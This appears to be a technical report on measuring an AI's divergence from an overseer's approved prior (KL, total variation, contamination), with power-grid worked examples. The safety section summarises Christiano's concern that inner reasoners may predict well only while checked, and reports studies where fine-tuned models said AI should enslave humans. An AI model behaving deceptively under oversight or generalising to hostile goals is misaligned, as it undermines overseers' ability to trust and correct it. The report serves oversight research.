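# Measuring how far an AI's beliefs stray from a sanctioned reference prior

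## What it means to compare an AI's prior with an approved one

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to some hypotheses before it sees a particular piece of evidence. For example, a doctor may think that one in a hundred patients with a certain cough has pneumonia, and a spam filter may start by giving each message a 20% chance of being junk. The agent revises its probabilities when it sees the evidence, and the revised set is called the posterior. Two agents can see the same evidence, reason equally well and still reach very different posteriors because they started from different priors, so anyone responsible for an AI system has a reason to care about its prior.

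Suppose an overseer, perhaps a developer or a regulator, has approved one prior for an AI. This report calls it the reference prior, though statisticians also use that term for a rule that picks an uninformative prior. Whose beliefs the overseer should approve is a separate question. The AI's actual prior will rarely match the approved one exactly, so the overseer needs a number for how far it strays. Statisticians have several such measures. Most of the relevant theory comes from robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

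### From prior to posterior

An AI might have to judge a proposed change to the controls of a power grid. It considers three hypotheses: the change is safe (H1), it will do minor harm (H2), or it will cause a rare disaster (H3). In this example, the damage under the three hypotheses is 0, 1 and 1,000, measured in the same unit. The reference prior gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001.

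Now the AI simulates the change and an alarm goes off. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the evidence that actually turned up. Say an alarm had probability 0.1 if the change is safe, 0.5 if it does minor harm and 1 if it leads to disaster. Bayes' rule then multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

posterior(h) = prior(h) × likelihood(h) / Z

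The three products are 0.09, 0.04995 and 0.0001, and their sum Z is 0.14005. Dividing each product by Z gives a posterior of about 0.643, 0.357 and 0.0007. Disaster is about seven times as likely as it was under the prior, but still very unlikely. Z, the evidence term, is the average likelihood under the prior, so it is small when the evidence is surprising.

Bayes' rule has no step that corrects the prior. In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2014) write the posterior as proportional to the likelihood times the prior, so a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

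### Three things that go by the name of an AI's prior

The power-grid AI has the simplest sort of prior, a list of hypotheses with a number beside each. Some systems do contain such **explicit weights**. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), for example, a language model reads a description of a dataset, but not the data, and writes a bell-curve prior for every coefficient in a regression, as a mean and a spread. The numbers are saved in a file, so anyone can later inspect them and calculate how far they are from an approved prior without access to the model.

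A prior over hypotheses also implies probabilities for observations, which make up its **predictive distribution**. The reference prior gives an alarm probability 0.14005, the same sum that appeared as Z. The prior (0.9125, 0.0774, 0.0101) gives an alarm the same probability but makes disaster 101 times as likely as the reference does. Watching for alarms could not distinguish the two priors, though some other observation might. Two agents can therefore make the same predictions about what they will see while disagreeing by a factor of a hundred about the probability of a hypothesis. If they share the same likelihoods, equal priors always give equal predictions.

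A neural network usually has learned or built-in tendencies to fill the gaps in its data in some ways and not others, rather than a list of hypotheses. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) expresses such tendencies as a probability distribution for a small case, the rules that assign a 0 or a 1 to every string of seven bits. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2^128 possible rules, about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew a hundred million random settings of a network's parameters and recorded which rule each setting produced. A rule's prior probability is its chance of turning up in such a draw, before any training. Simple rules turned up exponentially more often than complicated ones.

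That preference for simplicity helps networks generalize when the target is simple. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. A learner with no preference among the rules did no better than chance, and networks with a weakened preference for simplicity did markedly worse on simple targets than those with a strong preference.

A network's built-in prior is real, and measurable in small cases, but nobody has shown that an overseer ought to approve it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) rejects the idea that this prior can stand in for Solomonoff's universal prior, a theoretical ideal that ranks all computable hypotheses by simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that recent accounts of why networks generalise appeal to the simplicity of individual models without proving that such simplicity leads to good generalisation.

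Researchers have to infer a full-sized language model's prior from its behaviour. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) treat the log-odds a model gives to its possible answers as the sum of a prior shared across all prompts, the evidence in the particular prompt, and noise. They then choose prompts that supply no evidence, to isolate the prior. In one test, they showed small open models from Google and Meta random strings of letters and asked which of 26 alphabet shifts had produced them. A model with no preference would spread its answers evenly. One of the Google models put most of its weight around a single shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of three, while the Meta model spread its weight more widely.

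Cheng and colleagues do not assume that the model stores such a prior or reasons by Bayes' rule. They treat the inferred distribution as a surrogate that summarizes how the model behaves. They have tested the method only where the prompt's contribution is constant, which excludes most uses of language models.

The formulas for comparing distributions apply directly to explicit prior weights and to predictive distributions, which are distributions over observations. For a trained network, someone first has to construct a surrogate distribution, and the measured distance from the reference can be no more trustworthy than that construction.

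### Why the prior is a safety matter

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that training a neural network implicitly uses the wrong prior, so the network needs more data than it should and generalises in ways that people do not endorse. He grants that this is not obviously a safety problem. If neural networks are what works, safe and unsafe systems will both use them, and the bad prior might handicap both equally.

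He gives two reasons to doubt that it will. One is that the mismatch may do more damage on some questions than on others. An AI that serves people's real interests has to answer questions where the truth is hard to find, while an AI with a simpler goal may never need to. If the mismatch does more damage on those questions, it will handicap the safe system more.

His other reason concerns very broad priors, called universal priors. A universal prior gives any sequence of observations at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any other computable prior gives it. Its predictions therefore cannot be badly wrong given enough data, but they can be when data is limited, because some of its hypotheses are programs that themselves reason, using better priors than the crude one that contains them. Such a reasoner may predict the data best and so come to dominate. If it has goals of its own,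 it has a reason to predict well while somebody can check the predictions, but perhaps not afterwards. Christiano is unsure how serious either problem is in practice, but he sees both as very large obstacles in theory. His preferred remedy is to give the outer system a prior good enough that no reasoner inside it has a better one.

Measuring how far a system's prior lies from an endorsed one is a natural way to quantify the mismatch Christiano describes, though he does not propose this measure and it is inferred from his argument. His argument also implies that if overseers hold an AI tightly to a poor approved prior, they recreate the situation he fears, in which something inside the system can do better than the system's official beliefs.

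Language models have since generalised in ways that nobody endorsed. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. It then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about half.

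Later work suggests that the effect is more predictable and less robust than it first appeared. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the closer a prompt was to the harmful training data in the model's internal representation before that training, the worse the answer tended to be afterwards. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across twelve settings. Rewriting the same content in a different format, from advice to code or the reverse, roughly halved the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle, because an apparently instant cure for misaligned models depended largely on the length of the training responses.

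None of these experiments measured a prior, but the result from Li and colleagues fits the general picture because the direction in which the model would generalise was already there before the new data. An overseer who looks only at the training data will miss that.

### Limiting a prior and checking it

The distance from the reference prior can serve as a constraint or as an audit measure. With a constraint, the overseer sets a maximum distance in advance, and the designers or the training process must keep the AI's prior within it. In an audit, somebody estimates the prior the AI ended up with and reports its distance from the reference. Cheng and colleagues recover a distribution from a finished model without changing the model, so their work is a starting point for an audit.

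A measure could be excellent for constraining a system and close to useless for auditing one, or the reverse. Designers must be able to compute and enforce a constraint while they build the system, and the overseer must find every prior it allows acceptable. An audit concerns only one prior, but the auditor must estimate it from whatever evidence they can get from the system.

Statisticians have mostly studied something similar to this constraint. Their standard method, as Watson and Holmes describe it, is to write down the best prior that time and ability allow, then see how much the conclusions change across a neighbourhood of priors, meaning all those within some distance of the original. They do this because they accept that the original prior is imperfect. Watson and Holmes quote De Finetti, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, as saying that any opinion is "only vaguely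 acceptable", and cite Berger's assumption that nobody can ever elicit a prior without error. An overseer's reference prior must also be imperfect, which is a good reason not to require the AI's prior to match it exactly.

Statisticians use a neighbourhood of priors to express doubt about their own prior, whereas an overseer uses one to express tolerance for somebody else's. The mathematics is the same, but only some of the statistical advice on choosing a neighbourhood applies to oversight. In *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, Pericchi (1998) distinguishes a class of reasonable priors, in which each member has to make sense on its own, from a reasonable class of priors, in which only the class as a whole matters. A constraint on an AI needs the first kind, because the AI will hold just one of the priors and the overseer may not be able to choose which one.

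Pericchi also repeats Berger's criteria for a good class of priors: it should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, extensible to higher dimensions, and big enough to reflect the uncertainty in the prior. The overseer has to reverse the last criterion and ask whether the neighbourhood is small enough to exclude priors that nobody would have approved.

### The candidate measures

P is the AI's prior and R is the reference prior. The definitions below follow Gibbs and Su (2002), *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, unless another source is cited.

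**Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** is the expected logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The answer depends on which distribution supplies the expectation, so there are two versions:

KL(AI from reference) = Σ P(h) ln [P(h) / R(h)]

KL(reference from AI) = Σ R(h) ln [R(h) / P(h)]

By convention, a term multiplied by zero counts as zero, and a term with zero only in the denominator is infinite. KL(reference from AI) is therefore infinite whenever the AI gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under the reference, and KL(AI from reference) is infinite whenever the AI gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under the reference. The KL neighbourhood that Watson and Holmes discuss uses KL(AI from reference).

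**Total variation (TV)** is the largest difference in probability that the two priors give to any one event. For a list of hypotheses it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |P(h) − R(h)|

It runs from 0 to 1 and is the same in both directions. Pinsker's inequality ties it to KL:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

The inequality holds for either direction of KL. For example, capping KL at 0.02 nats guarantees that no event differs in probability by more than 0.1. A cap on TV does not limit KL, which can be infinite even when TV is tiny.

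**Contamination** treats the AI's prior as a mixture. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, consider all priors of the form

P = (1 − ε) R + ε Q

where Q is some other distribution and ε is the amount of error in the original prior that the analyst thinks possible. To turn this into a distance, ask for the smallest ε that produces the AI's prior when Q can be anything at all. Mixing can raise a hypothesis's probability freely, but it cannot push it below (1 − ε) times the reference value. The smallest ε is therefore the largest proportional cut that any hypothesis has suffered, the maximum over h of 1 − P(h)/R(h). Gibbs and Su list the same quantity under the name of separation distance. It is never smaller than TV.

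**Wasserstein distance** is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one prior into the other. It needs a ground metric, a chosen distance between the individual hypotheses. In the power-grid example the obvious choice is the difference in damage, which puts H1 and H2 one unit apart and H1 and H3 a thousand. When the hypotheses lie along a line, as they do here, the formula is

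W = ∫ |F_P(x) − F_R(x)| dx

where F_P(x) is the probability that prior P gives to damage of x or less, and F_R(x) is the same for the reference.

### Three AIs and one reference

Suppose the overseer has three candidate AIs for the power grid, each with explicit weights on the same hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Damage | Reference | AI A | AI B | AI C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, safe | 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.9001 |
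| H2, minor harm | 1 | 0.0999 | 0.1499 | 0.0999 | 0.0999 |
| H3, rare disaster | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0 |

AI A gives minor harm a somewhat higher probability than the reference does and gives disaster the same probability. AI B has moved one percentage point from "safe" to "rare disaster". AI C has moved almost no probability, but it now gives disaster a probability of zero. Their distances from the reference are as follows.

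| Measure | AI A | AI B | AI C | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | A |
| KL(AI from reference) | 0.0122 | 0.0367 | 0.0001 | B |
| KL(reference from AI) | 0.0109 | 0.0096 | infinite | C |
| Smallest contamination ε | 0.056 | 0.011 | 1 | C |
| Wasserstein | 0.05 | 10 | 0.1 | B |

Each of the three AIs is the furthest from the reference on some measure and the nearest on another. A is the furthest on TV and the nearest on Wasserstein distance. Swapping the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence moves B from the furthest, on KL(AI from reference), to the nearest, on KL(reference from AI).

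B's reversal comes from the weight each version of KL gives to disaster. B makes disaster 101 times as likely as the reference does, and the logarithm of 101 is about 4.6. KL(AI from reference) weights that logarithm by B's own probability of disaster, 0.0101, which contributes 0.047 nats, much more than the other term. KL(reference from AI) weights it by the reference's probability, 0.0001, which contributes almost nothing. An overseer who set a limit of 0.02 nats would reject B and accept C under KL(AI from reference), and do the opposite under KL(reference from AI).

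C has a TV of 0.0001, so no event's probability differs from the reference by more than 0.0001, which most people would call a near-perfect match. Yet its contamination ε is 1, the highest possible value, because C gives disaster zero probability. Any mixture that keeps a share of the reference also keeps a share of its probability of disaster, so matching C requires discarding the reference entirely.

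In this example, the Wasserstein figures equal the change in expected damage. Expected damage is about 0.2 under the reference, 0.25 under A, 10.2 under B and 0.1 under C. B's Wasserstein distance from the reference is therefore two hundred times A's, even though A moves five times as much probability.

Pinsker's inequality holds throughout, but its bound is much too loose to rank A and B. For B, the bound computed from KL(AI from reference) is a TV of at most 0.135, while the true TV is 0.01.

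The choice between TV and KL can matter even without numbers as extreme as a disaster at one in ten thousand with a damage of a thousand. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions with the uniform distribution on ten points. One puts 0.6 on a single point and 0.1 on each of four others, and the other puts 0.2 on each of five points. Both have a TV of exactly 0.5 from uniform, but their KL divergences from it are 1.075 and 0.693. They differ because KL depends on how unevenly the moved probability is spread, as well as on how much has moved in total, which is all that TV measures.

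So an overseer could defend naming A, B or C as the AI that strays furthest, using a respectable formula for each answer. The measures give different answers because they define straying differently. The rest of this report covers that disagreement and what an overseer should do about it.

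## The case for KL divergence

The main attraction of KL divergence is its direct meaning in terms of forecasts. Log loss is a standard way to score a forecaster, and gives a loss of −ln p nats to someone who assigned probability p to what happened. The loss is 0.69 nats for a forecast of 50%, 4.6 nats for 1%, and infinite for zero. KL(reference from AI) is the average extra log loss from using the AI's probabilities when the reference probabilities are right. An overseer who trusts the reference can read it as the forecasting accuracy lost by letting the AI keep its own prior.

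### A limit on total forecasting error

An AI mostly forecasts observations, and the overseer's limit applies to its prior over hypotheses. The chain rule connects the two. The probability of a hypothesis h together with an observation x is the probability of h times the probability of x given h, so the log ratio splits into two parts:

ln [R(h, x) / P(h, x)] = ln [R(h) / P(h)] + ln [R(x | h) / P(x | h)]

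Averaging under the reference turns each part into a KL divergence. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, split the divergence over a parameter and a future observation in this way. If the AI and the reference share the same likelihoods, the last term is zero, and the divergence over pairs equals the divergence between the priors. The same pair also splits in the other order, into the probability of x and the probability of h given x. Setting the two results equal gives

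KL between priors = KL between predictions + average KL between posteriors

with the reference first in every term. KL is never negative, so the predictions cannot diverge by more than the priors do.

This holds when x is a whole sequence of observations. A second use of the chain rule, which *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (2018) writes out, shows that the divergence over a sequence is the sum of the expected divergences of the successive predictions. Therefore, if the reference is right,

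total expected extra log loss ≤ KL(reference from AI)

however many predictions the AI makes. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) has a related bound on a learner's average error when its likelihood is right and its prior is wrong. The wrong prior contributes KL(true prior from learner's prior) divided by the number of predictions, so its share of the average shrinks towards zero.

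In the power-grid example, AI B has a KL(reference from AI) of 0.0096 nats. Its expected total extra log loss cannot exceed this amount, however many predictions it makes. A single observation of whether the alarm goes off accounts for about 0.0003 nats, and the remaining 0.0093 is the average divergence between the posteriors.

AI C has no such guarantee, because it gives disaster zero probability. Suppose the simulation can run repeatedly, with independent alarms. If the change leads to disaster, the alarm goes off every time. C becomes nearly certain of minor harm and gives the next alarm a 50% chance, so it loses 0.69 nats on every further run.

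A related bound drops the assumption that the reference is right. *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2022) proves that, for any sequence of data, a Bayesian forecaster's total log loss is at most a weighted average of the hypotheses' total losses, for any choice of weights, plus the KL divergence of those weights from the forecaster's prior. With all the weight on one hypothesis, the KL term is −ln P(h). If the disaster hypothesis is true, a forecaster with the reference prior can lose up to 9.2 nats more than one who knew this from the start. For B the figure is 4.6, so B's departure from the reference would help it in this case.

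All these guarantees are about forecasts, and log loss doesn't depend on the stakes. That is why AI A scores slightly worse than B on KL(reference from AI), even though A's departure from the reference is much less dangerous.

### Relabelled and impossible hypotheses

KL does not depend on how anyone names or scales the hypotheses. If one engineer describes a component by its failure rate and another uses the logarithm of that rate, their probability densities differ. But the change of scale multiplies both priors' densities by the same factor at each point, and that factor cancels in the ratio of densities that KL uses. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), point out that a whole family of divergences built from such ratios has this property, so the property is an advantage over Wasserstein distance more than over TV.

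Merging hypotheses can hide a difference between the AI's beliefs and the reference. If the overseer combines minor harm and disaster into one hypothesis, "some harm", the reference gives it a probability of 0.10 and B gives it 0.11. B's KL(AI from reference) then drops from 0.0367 to 0.0005 nats. The overseer therefore has to separate the hypotheses that matter before measuring the divergence.

If KL(AI from reference) is finite, the AI also assigns zero probability to anything the reference assigns zero probability. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) uses this property to restrict how a model can be wrong. Its models describe quantities that drift over time with random jitter. Over any finite period, a finite divergence allows an alternative model to change the drift but not the size of the jitter. This leaves only alternatives that are hard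 to distinguish from the original using limited data, which is the purpose of the restriction. An overseer who keeps the divergence finite prevents the AI from adopting any hypothesis that the reference has ruled out, including one ruled out by mistake.

### The worst prior within the limit

An overseer who sets a limit of C nats will want to know how bad an acceptable prior can be. Let L(h) be the loss if h is true. The task is to find the prior with the highest expected loss among all those with KL(AI from reference) of at most C. For any positive number λ, define a tilted prior:

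T(h) = R(h) exp[λL(h)] / M, where M = Σ R(h) exp[λL(h)]

Substituting this into the definition of KL gives, for every prior P,

λ × expected loss under P = KL(P from R) + ln M − KL(P from T)

The first term on the right is at most C, and the last can only reduce the total. The expected loss is therefore at most (C + ln M) / λ, and P reaches this bound only if it is the tilted prior and uses up the whole limit. A search over every possible prior has become a search for one number, the λ at which the tilted prior lies exactly C nats from the reference. (If C is large enough to allow all the probability to go to the worst hypothesis, no search is needed.)

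With the power-grid losses of 0, 1 and 1,000 and a limit of 0.02 nats, λ is about 0.0042. The tilted prior gives disaster a probability of 0.0063, which is 63 times the reference value, and leaves the odds between the other two hypotheses almost unchanged. Expected damage rises from 0.2 to 6.4. An overseer who finds this increase unacceptable knows that the limit is too loose, without imagining any particular bad prior.

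This way of thinking came from robust control theory, which Watson and Holmes credit mainly to Peter Whittle. Engineers use it to design controllers that still work when their model of the system is somewhat wrong. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues brought it into economics. Their decision maker has one approximating model and imagines a malevolent opponent who may replace it with any other model within a set KL divergence of it. They show that the resulting decisions match those of someone who trusts the model but is more averse to risk, and also those of someone with suitably pessimistic beliefs.

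Most of that work concerns errors in the model, but Hansen and Sargent also apply the method to a baseline prior, which is the overseer's case. They either limit the total divergence or penalize each nat of it. With a penalty of ξ per nat, the worst expected loss after subtracting the penalty is ξ ln Σ R(h) exp[L(h)/ξ], so λ is 1/ξ. They also describe Ho (2023), who limits the KL divergence between priors and then looks for the worst posterior expectation. In Ho's method, the worst prior usually depends on the observed data.

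### Testing a decision with tilted beliefs

Watson and Holmes apply the tilt to a posterior. They draw samples from the posterior, weight each by the exponential of λ times its loss, and recalculate the expected loss. Raising λ widens the neighbourhood. They repeat this for each available decision and look for the radius at which the decision that was originally best stops being so. Only quantities that affect the loss enter the neighbourhood, which keeps the method practical for large models.

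One of their applications is breast cancer screening. The model follows women from good health to a tumour without symptoms, and then to symptoms or death, with parameters estimated from an earlier screening study. A schedule sets a starting age and an interval between screens. Each screen adds 0.001 to the loss, and a tumour that screening misses, or that appears before screening starts, adds 1. Under the original posterior, the best schedule starts at 59 and repeats every 15 months. Within even a small KL neighbourhood of that posterior, starting at 55 has a lower worst-case loss than starting at 59.

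The schedules differ very little in expected loss, so the decision is less fragile than it looks. Watson and Holmes therefore distinguish between decision robustness, where the best action stays the same, and loss robustness, where the expected loss of the chosen action stays about the same. The screening problem has only loss robustness, which an overseer should probably care about more, since an AI that picks a different but equally good action has done no harm.

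Watson and Holmes also argue that KL is the only suitable divergence in a broad family. They require that tilting by the loss on one batch of data and then by the loss on the rest give the same answer as tilting by the total loss. KL meets this requirement because it tilts by an exponential of the loss, and exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b). The proof shows that no other divergence in the family meets it.

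### Heavy tails and other objections

The tilt fails when losses have heavy tails, meaning the probability of a loss falls only as a power of its size. The exponential then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so M is infinite for every positive λ. *What's in a ball?* (2015) calls this a major drawback because even arbitrarily small KL neighbourhoods contain implausible models with infinite expected values.

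For example, suppose that under the reference the chance of a loss above x is 1/x², for x of at least 1, so the expected loss is 2. Under another prior the chance is 1/x, and the expected loss is infinite. The second prior is only 0.31 nats from the reference. Mixing 1% of it into the reference produces a prior that is at most 0.0031 nats away but still has an infinite expected loss. The mixture's TV distance from the reference is also at most 0.01, so switching to TV would not help.

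Watson and Holmes reply that losses are bounded in almost every applied problem and that anyone can cap them, for instance at the GDP of the United States. A cap makes the worst case finite, but its size can then depend heavily on the cap chosen. If disaster in the power-grid example caused a million units of damage instead of a thousand, the worst prior within 0.02 nats would still give it a probability of about 0.0063, and expected damage would be about 6,300.

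The other remedy is to change the divergence. *What's in a ball?* describes a proposal by Glasserman and Xu (2014) to use polynomial divergences, which rise with a power of the probability ratio and include KL as a limiting case. With a power of two, the mixture above is infinitely far from the reference, so any finite limit excludes it. But *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) shows that when the reference has a heavy tail, neighbourhoods defined by polynomial divergences still contain priors with strictly heavier tails, and the worst case still substantially overstates tail risk.

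Several statisticians and economists published comments on Watson and Holmes's proposal. Robert and Rousseau raised the sharpest doubts about KL in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*. They regard KL neighbourhoods as mathematically convenient but too abstract for anyone to choose a radius by intuition, and would rather directly bound some quantity of interest. Watson and Holmes themselves call the choice of radius an open problem.

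Robert and Rousseau also warn that, with a lot of data, a KL limit can make a conclusion look very stable even if the model is badly wrong. Shifting a bell curve by d standard deviations gives a KL divergence of d²/2 nats, so a limit of 0.1 nats allows a shift of about 0.45 standard deviations. With a hundred times as much data, the posterior is typically a tenth as wide, so the permitted shift is a tenth as large. They suspect that a neighbourhood based on absolute differences in probability might behave better, but are far from sure. This objection matters less for an overseer because a prior does not narrow as data arrive, but a reference prior that is overconfident from the start would cause the same problem.

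Their other complaint is that each possible action has its own worst-case distribution, which they think goes against Bayesian principles. They accept this when evaluating a given action, but not when choosing a new one. An overseer testing an AI's likely behaviour is evaluating a given action. They also see little reason for the requirement about batches of data, because they think the worst case is meaningful only once all the data are in. If they are right, the argument that KL is the only suitable divergence fails, but KL still has a simple formula.

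Grünwald (2016) is more favourable in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, where he says the approach "makes perfect sense" as long as the loss does not involve data already observed. When it does, he finds it odd to prepare for the worst about something no longer uncertain, and notes that in one such case Watson and Holmes switch from the worst distribution in the neighbourhood to the best. An overseer's losses usually lie in the future, so they meet his condition.

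### Which prior comes first

The forecasting guarantee uses KL(reference from AI), and the tilted worst case uses KL(AI from reference). The case for KL therefore relies on two different measures, and limiting one does not provide the benefits of limiting the other. The two measures differ most for rare events. The table shows what a limit of 0.1 nats allows in each direction.

| What the AI's prior may do | KL(AI from reference) | KL(reference from AI) |
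|---|---|---|
| Raise a one-in-a-million event to | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| Raise a one-in-a-trillion event to | 0.47% | 9.5% |
| Give probability to things the reference rules out | never | up to 9.5% in total |
| Rule out things the reference allows | up to 9.5% in total | never |

To see where the first row comes from, let q be the AI's probability for the event. With the AI's prior first, the largest term in the divergence is q ln(q / 0.000001), which grows with the ratio between the two probabilities. When q is 1.2%, the ratio is about 12,000 and its logarithm is 9.4, which makes the total divergence about 0.1 nats. With the reference first, the formula multiplies the logarithm by one in a million, so that term is negligible. Nearly all the divergence then comes from taking probability away from everything else, which contributes −ln(1 − q) and reaches 0.1 nats when q is 9.5%, however unlikely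 the event is under the reference.

Watson and Holmes put the alternative distribution first in the divergence. They call this perhaps the more natural choice, because it measures the expected log loss from relying on the approximate model when the alternative is true. Here, that means treating the AI's prior as the possible truth and the reference as the approximation, whereas the forecasting guarantee reverses these roles. Watson and Holmes also consider the reverse neighbourhood, but find no closed formula for its worst case and solve it numerically. In the power-grid example, a reverse limit of 0.02 nats lets the probability of disaster rise to about 2% and expected damage to about 20, roughly three times the figures for the other direction.

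The overseer can impose both limits. With both set at 0.02 nats, only A passes, which is a sensible result. When the weights are explicit, checking the second limit takes only one more sum. But the limit on KL(reference from AI) does little to protect rare hypotheses beyond keeping their probabilities above zero. A prior that satisfies both limits can still make disaster about 10^87 times less likely than the reference does, because the divergence multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by the reference's probability of disaster, which is only 0.0001.

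## The case for total variation and contamination

Robert and Rousseau complained that nobody can choose a KL radius by intuition. A contamination radius is easier to choose because it is a share of probability. Someone who says "I trust this prior, but I may be wrong about a tenth of it" has chosen ε = 0.1. If an overseer sets that radius, the AI must keep 90% of its weight on the approved prior and may distribute the other 10% however it likes.

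The idea comes from a wider argument that prior information is usually too vague for a single distribution and needs a class of them. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, traces this argument to the statistician I. J. Good. Peter Huber modeled data with outliers as a mixture in which a small fraction of the observations come from an unknown source, and in 1973 he applied the same mixtures to priors. Berger revived Good's argument in the 1980s. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes Berger's version, that a statistical answer is good only if any reasonable model and prior would lead to roughly the same answer.

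A TV radius is just as easy to read, since a limit of 0.05 means at most five percentage points on any event.

### Total variation and bounded losses

The TV limit bounds the difference in probability for every event, including those that nobody thought to check. Ruggeri (2018), in *Bayesian Robustness*, plots two priors with almost the same mean, median and mode, but one gives very high probability to a set of values that the other nearly rules out. An overseer who compared only these averages would judge the two priors a match, even though their TV distance is close to 1.

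A limit on every event is also a limit on every bounded loss. To turn the reference into the AI's prior, one has to take a total probability of TV away from some hypotheses and give it to others. Each unit of probability moved can change the expected loss by no more than the gap between the worst loss and the best, so

change in expected loss ≤ TV × (highest loss − lowest loss)

This bound is the tightest possible if we know only the range of the losses. For any two priors, a loss reaches the bound if it is highest on the hypotheses to which the AI assigns more probability than the reference does, and lowest on all the others. The best argument for TV is that an overseer who doesn't know what decisions the AI will face can still bound how much the AI's departure from the reference could matter to any of them.

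The same reasoning applies to predictions. The probability of an observation is an average of likelihoods, which lie between 0 and 1, so if the AI and the reference use the same likelihoods, their initial predictions differ by at most the TV distance between their priors. AI B's TV distance from the reference is 0.01, and it assigns an alarm a probability of 0.149, compared with the reference's 0.140.

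In the power-grid example, losses run from 0 to 1,000, so B's TV of 0.01 allows expected damage to change by up to 10. B reaches that maximum because it moved probability from the safest hypothesis to the worst. For AI A, the bound is 50 but the actual change is only 0.05. An overseer who wanted to keep expected damage within 1 unit of the reference would need a TV limit of 0.001, which would reject B but also A, whose actual change is well within 1 unit. A TV limit gives a reliable guarantee when the stakes are unknown, but it is stricter than necessary when they are known and very uneven.

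AI C has ruled out disaster altogether, yet it passes even the strict limit, with a TV of 0.0001. The low TV is correct, because C's forecasts go badly wrong only if the change leads to disaster, and the reference gives that a probability of one in ten thousand. But an overseer may well want an AI that can recognise a disaster when evidence for one arrives, and a limit on TV does not ensure that.

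### A guaranteed share for the reference

Contamination does ensure it. If P = (1 − ε)R + εQ, then for any event E

P(E) − R(E) = ε [Q(E) − R(E)]

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the TV distance is at most ε. Every contamination neighbourhood therefore lies inside the TV neighbourhood with the same radius. The reverse is not true, because C has a TV distance of 0.0001 but an ε of 1.

Every mixture (1 − ε)R + εQ gives each event at least (1 − ε) times its reference probability. Conversely, any prior that meets this bound is such a mixture. Martin (2022) gives a short proof in *Details from the Week 03a example*. Subtracting (1 − ε)R from the prior leaves a non-negative remainder that sums to ε, so dividing the remainder by ε gives a probability distribution, the contaminant Q. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that limiting the largest proportional cut in probability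 gives the same neighbourhood.

The subtraction is useful because it shows what an AI has added to the approved prior. For A, the smallest ε is 0.056 and the contaminant assigns 99.99% probability to minor harm. For B, the smallest ε is 0.011 and the contaminant assigns 90% probability to disaster. An overseer who sees both contaminants learns more than they would from the values of ε alone, and would probably worry about B first.

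The guaranteed share also protects rare hypotheses, whereas limiting KL divergence in either direction barely protects them. Under a contamination limit of 0.02, the probability the AI assigns to disaster must be at least 98% of the reference probability.

It also strengthens the forecasting guarantee. Suppose the AI and the reference share the same likelihoods. Whatever data arrive, the AI gave them at least (1 − ε) times the probability that the reference gave them, so

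AI's total log loss ≤ reference's total log loss − ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, the last term adds 0.105 nats in total, however many predictions are made. This guarantee holds for every possible sequence of data, whether the reference is right or wrong, while the KL guarantee held only on average and only if the reference was right.

Contamination does little more than TV to limit increases in the probability of unlikely events. Ruggeri compares what several neighbourhoods allow for such an event. With a radius of 0.1 and a reference probability of 1%, TV allows anything from 0 to 11%, and contamination allows 0.9% to 10.9%. B is therefore well within a contamination limit of 0.02 even though it makes disaster 101 times as likely. Ruggeri also lists a stricter neighbourhood that limits proportional increases as well as cuts in the probability of unlikely events. It would keep the same event between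 0.9% and 1.1%, and it would reject B.

Contamination is also easy to compute with. As *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) explains, every prior in the neighbourhood is an average of a few extreme ones, each of which puts the whole contaminant on a single hypothesis. An average cannot be worse than the worst thing in it, so the highest expected loss must occur at one of the extremes:

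highest expected loss = (1 − ε) × expected loss under R + ε × highest loss

For the power grid with ε = 0.01, that comes to about 10.2. Miranda, Montes and Destercke (2019), in *A Unifying Frame for Neighbourhood and Distortion Models*, count the extreme priors for several kinds of neighbourhood. With ten hypotheses, contamination has ten extreme priors and TV can have 6,300. They judge contamination the best model overall, but add that this depends on which property matters. TV is easier to use than the count suggests, at least for expected losses, because the largest expected loss can be found without listing the extreme priors, by moving probability from the least harmful hypotheses to the most harmful one.

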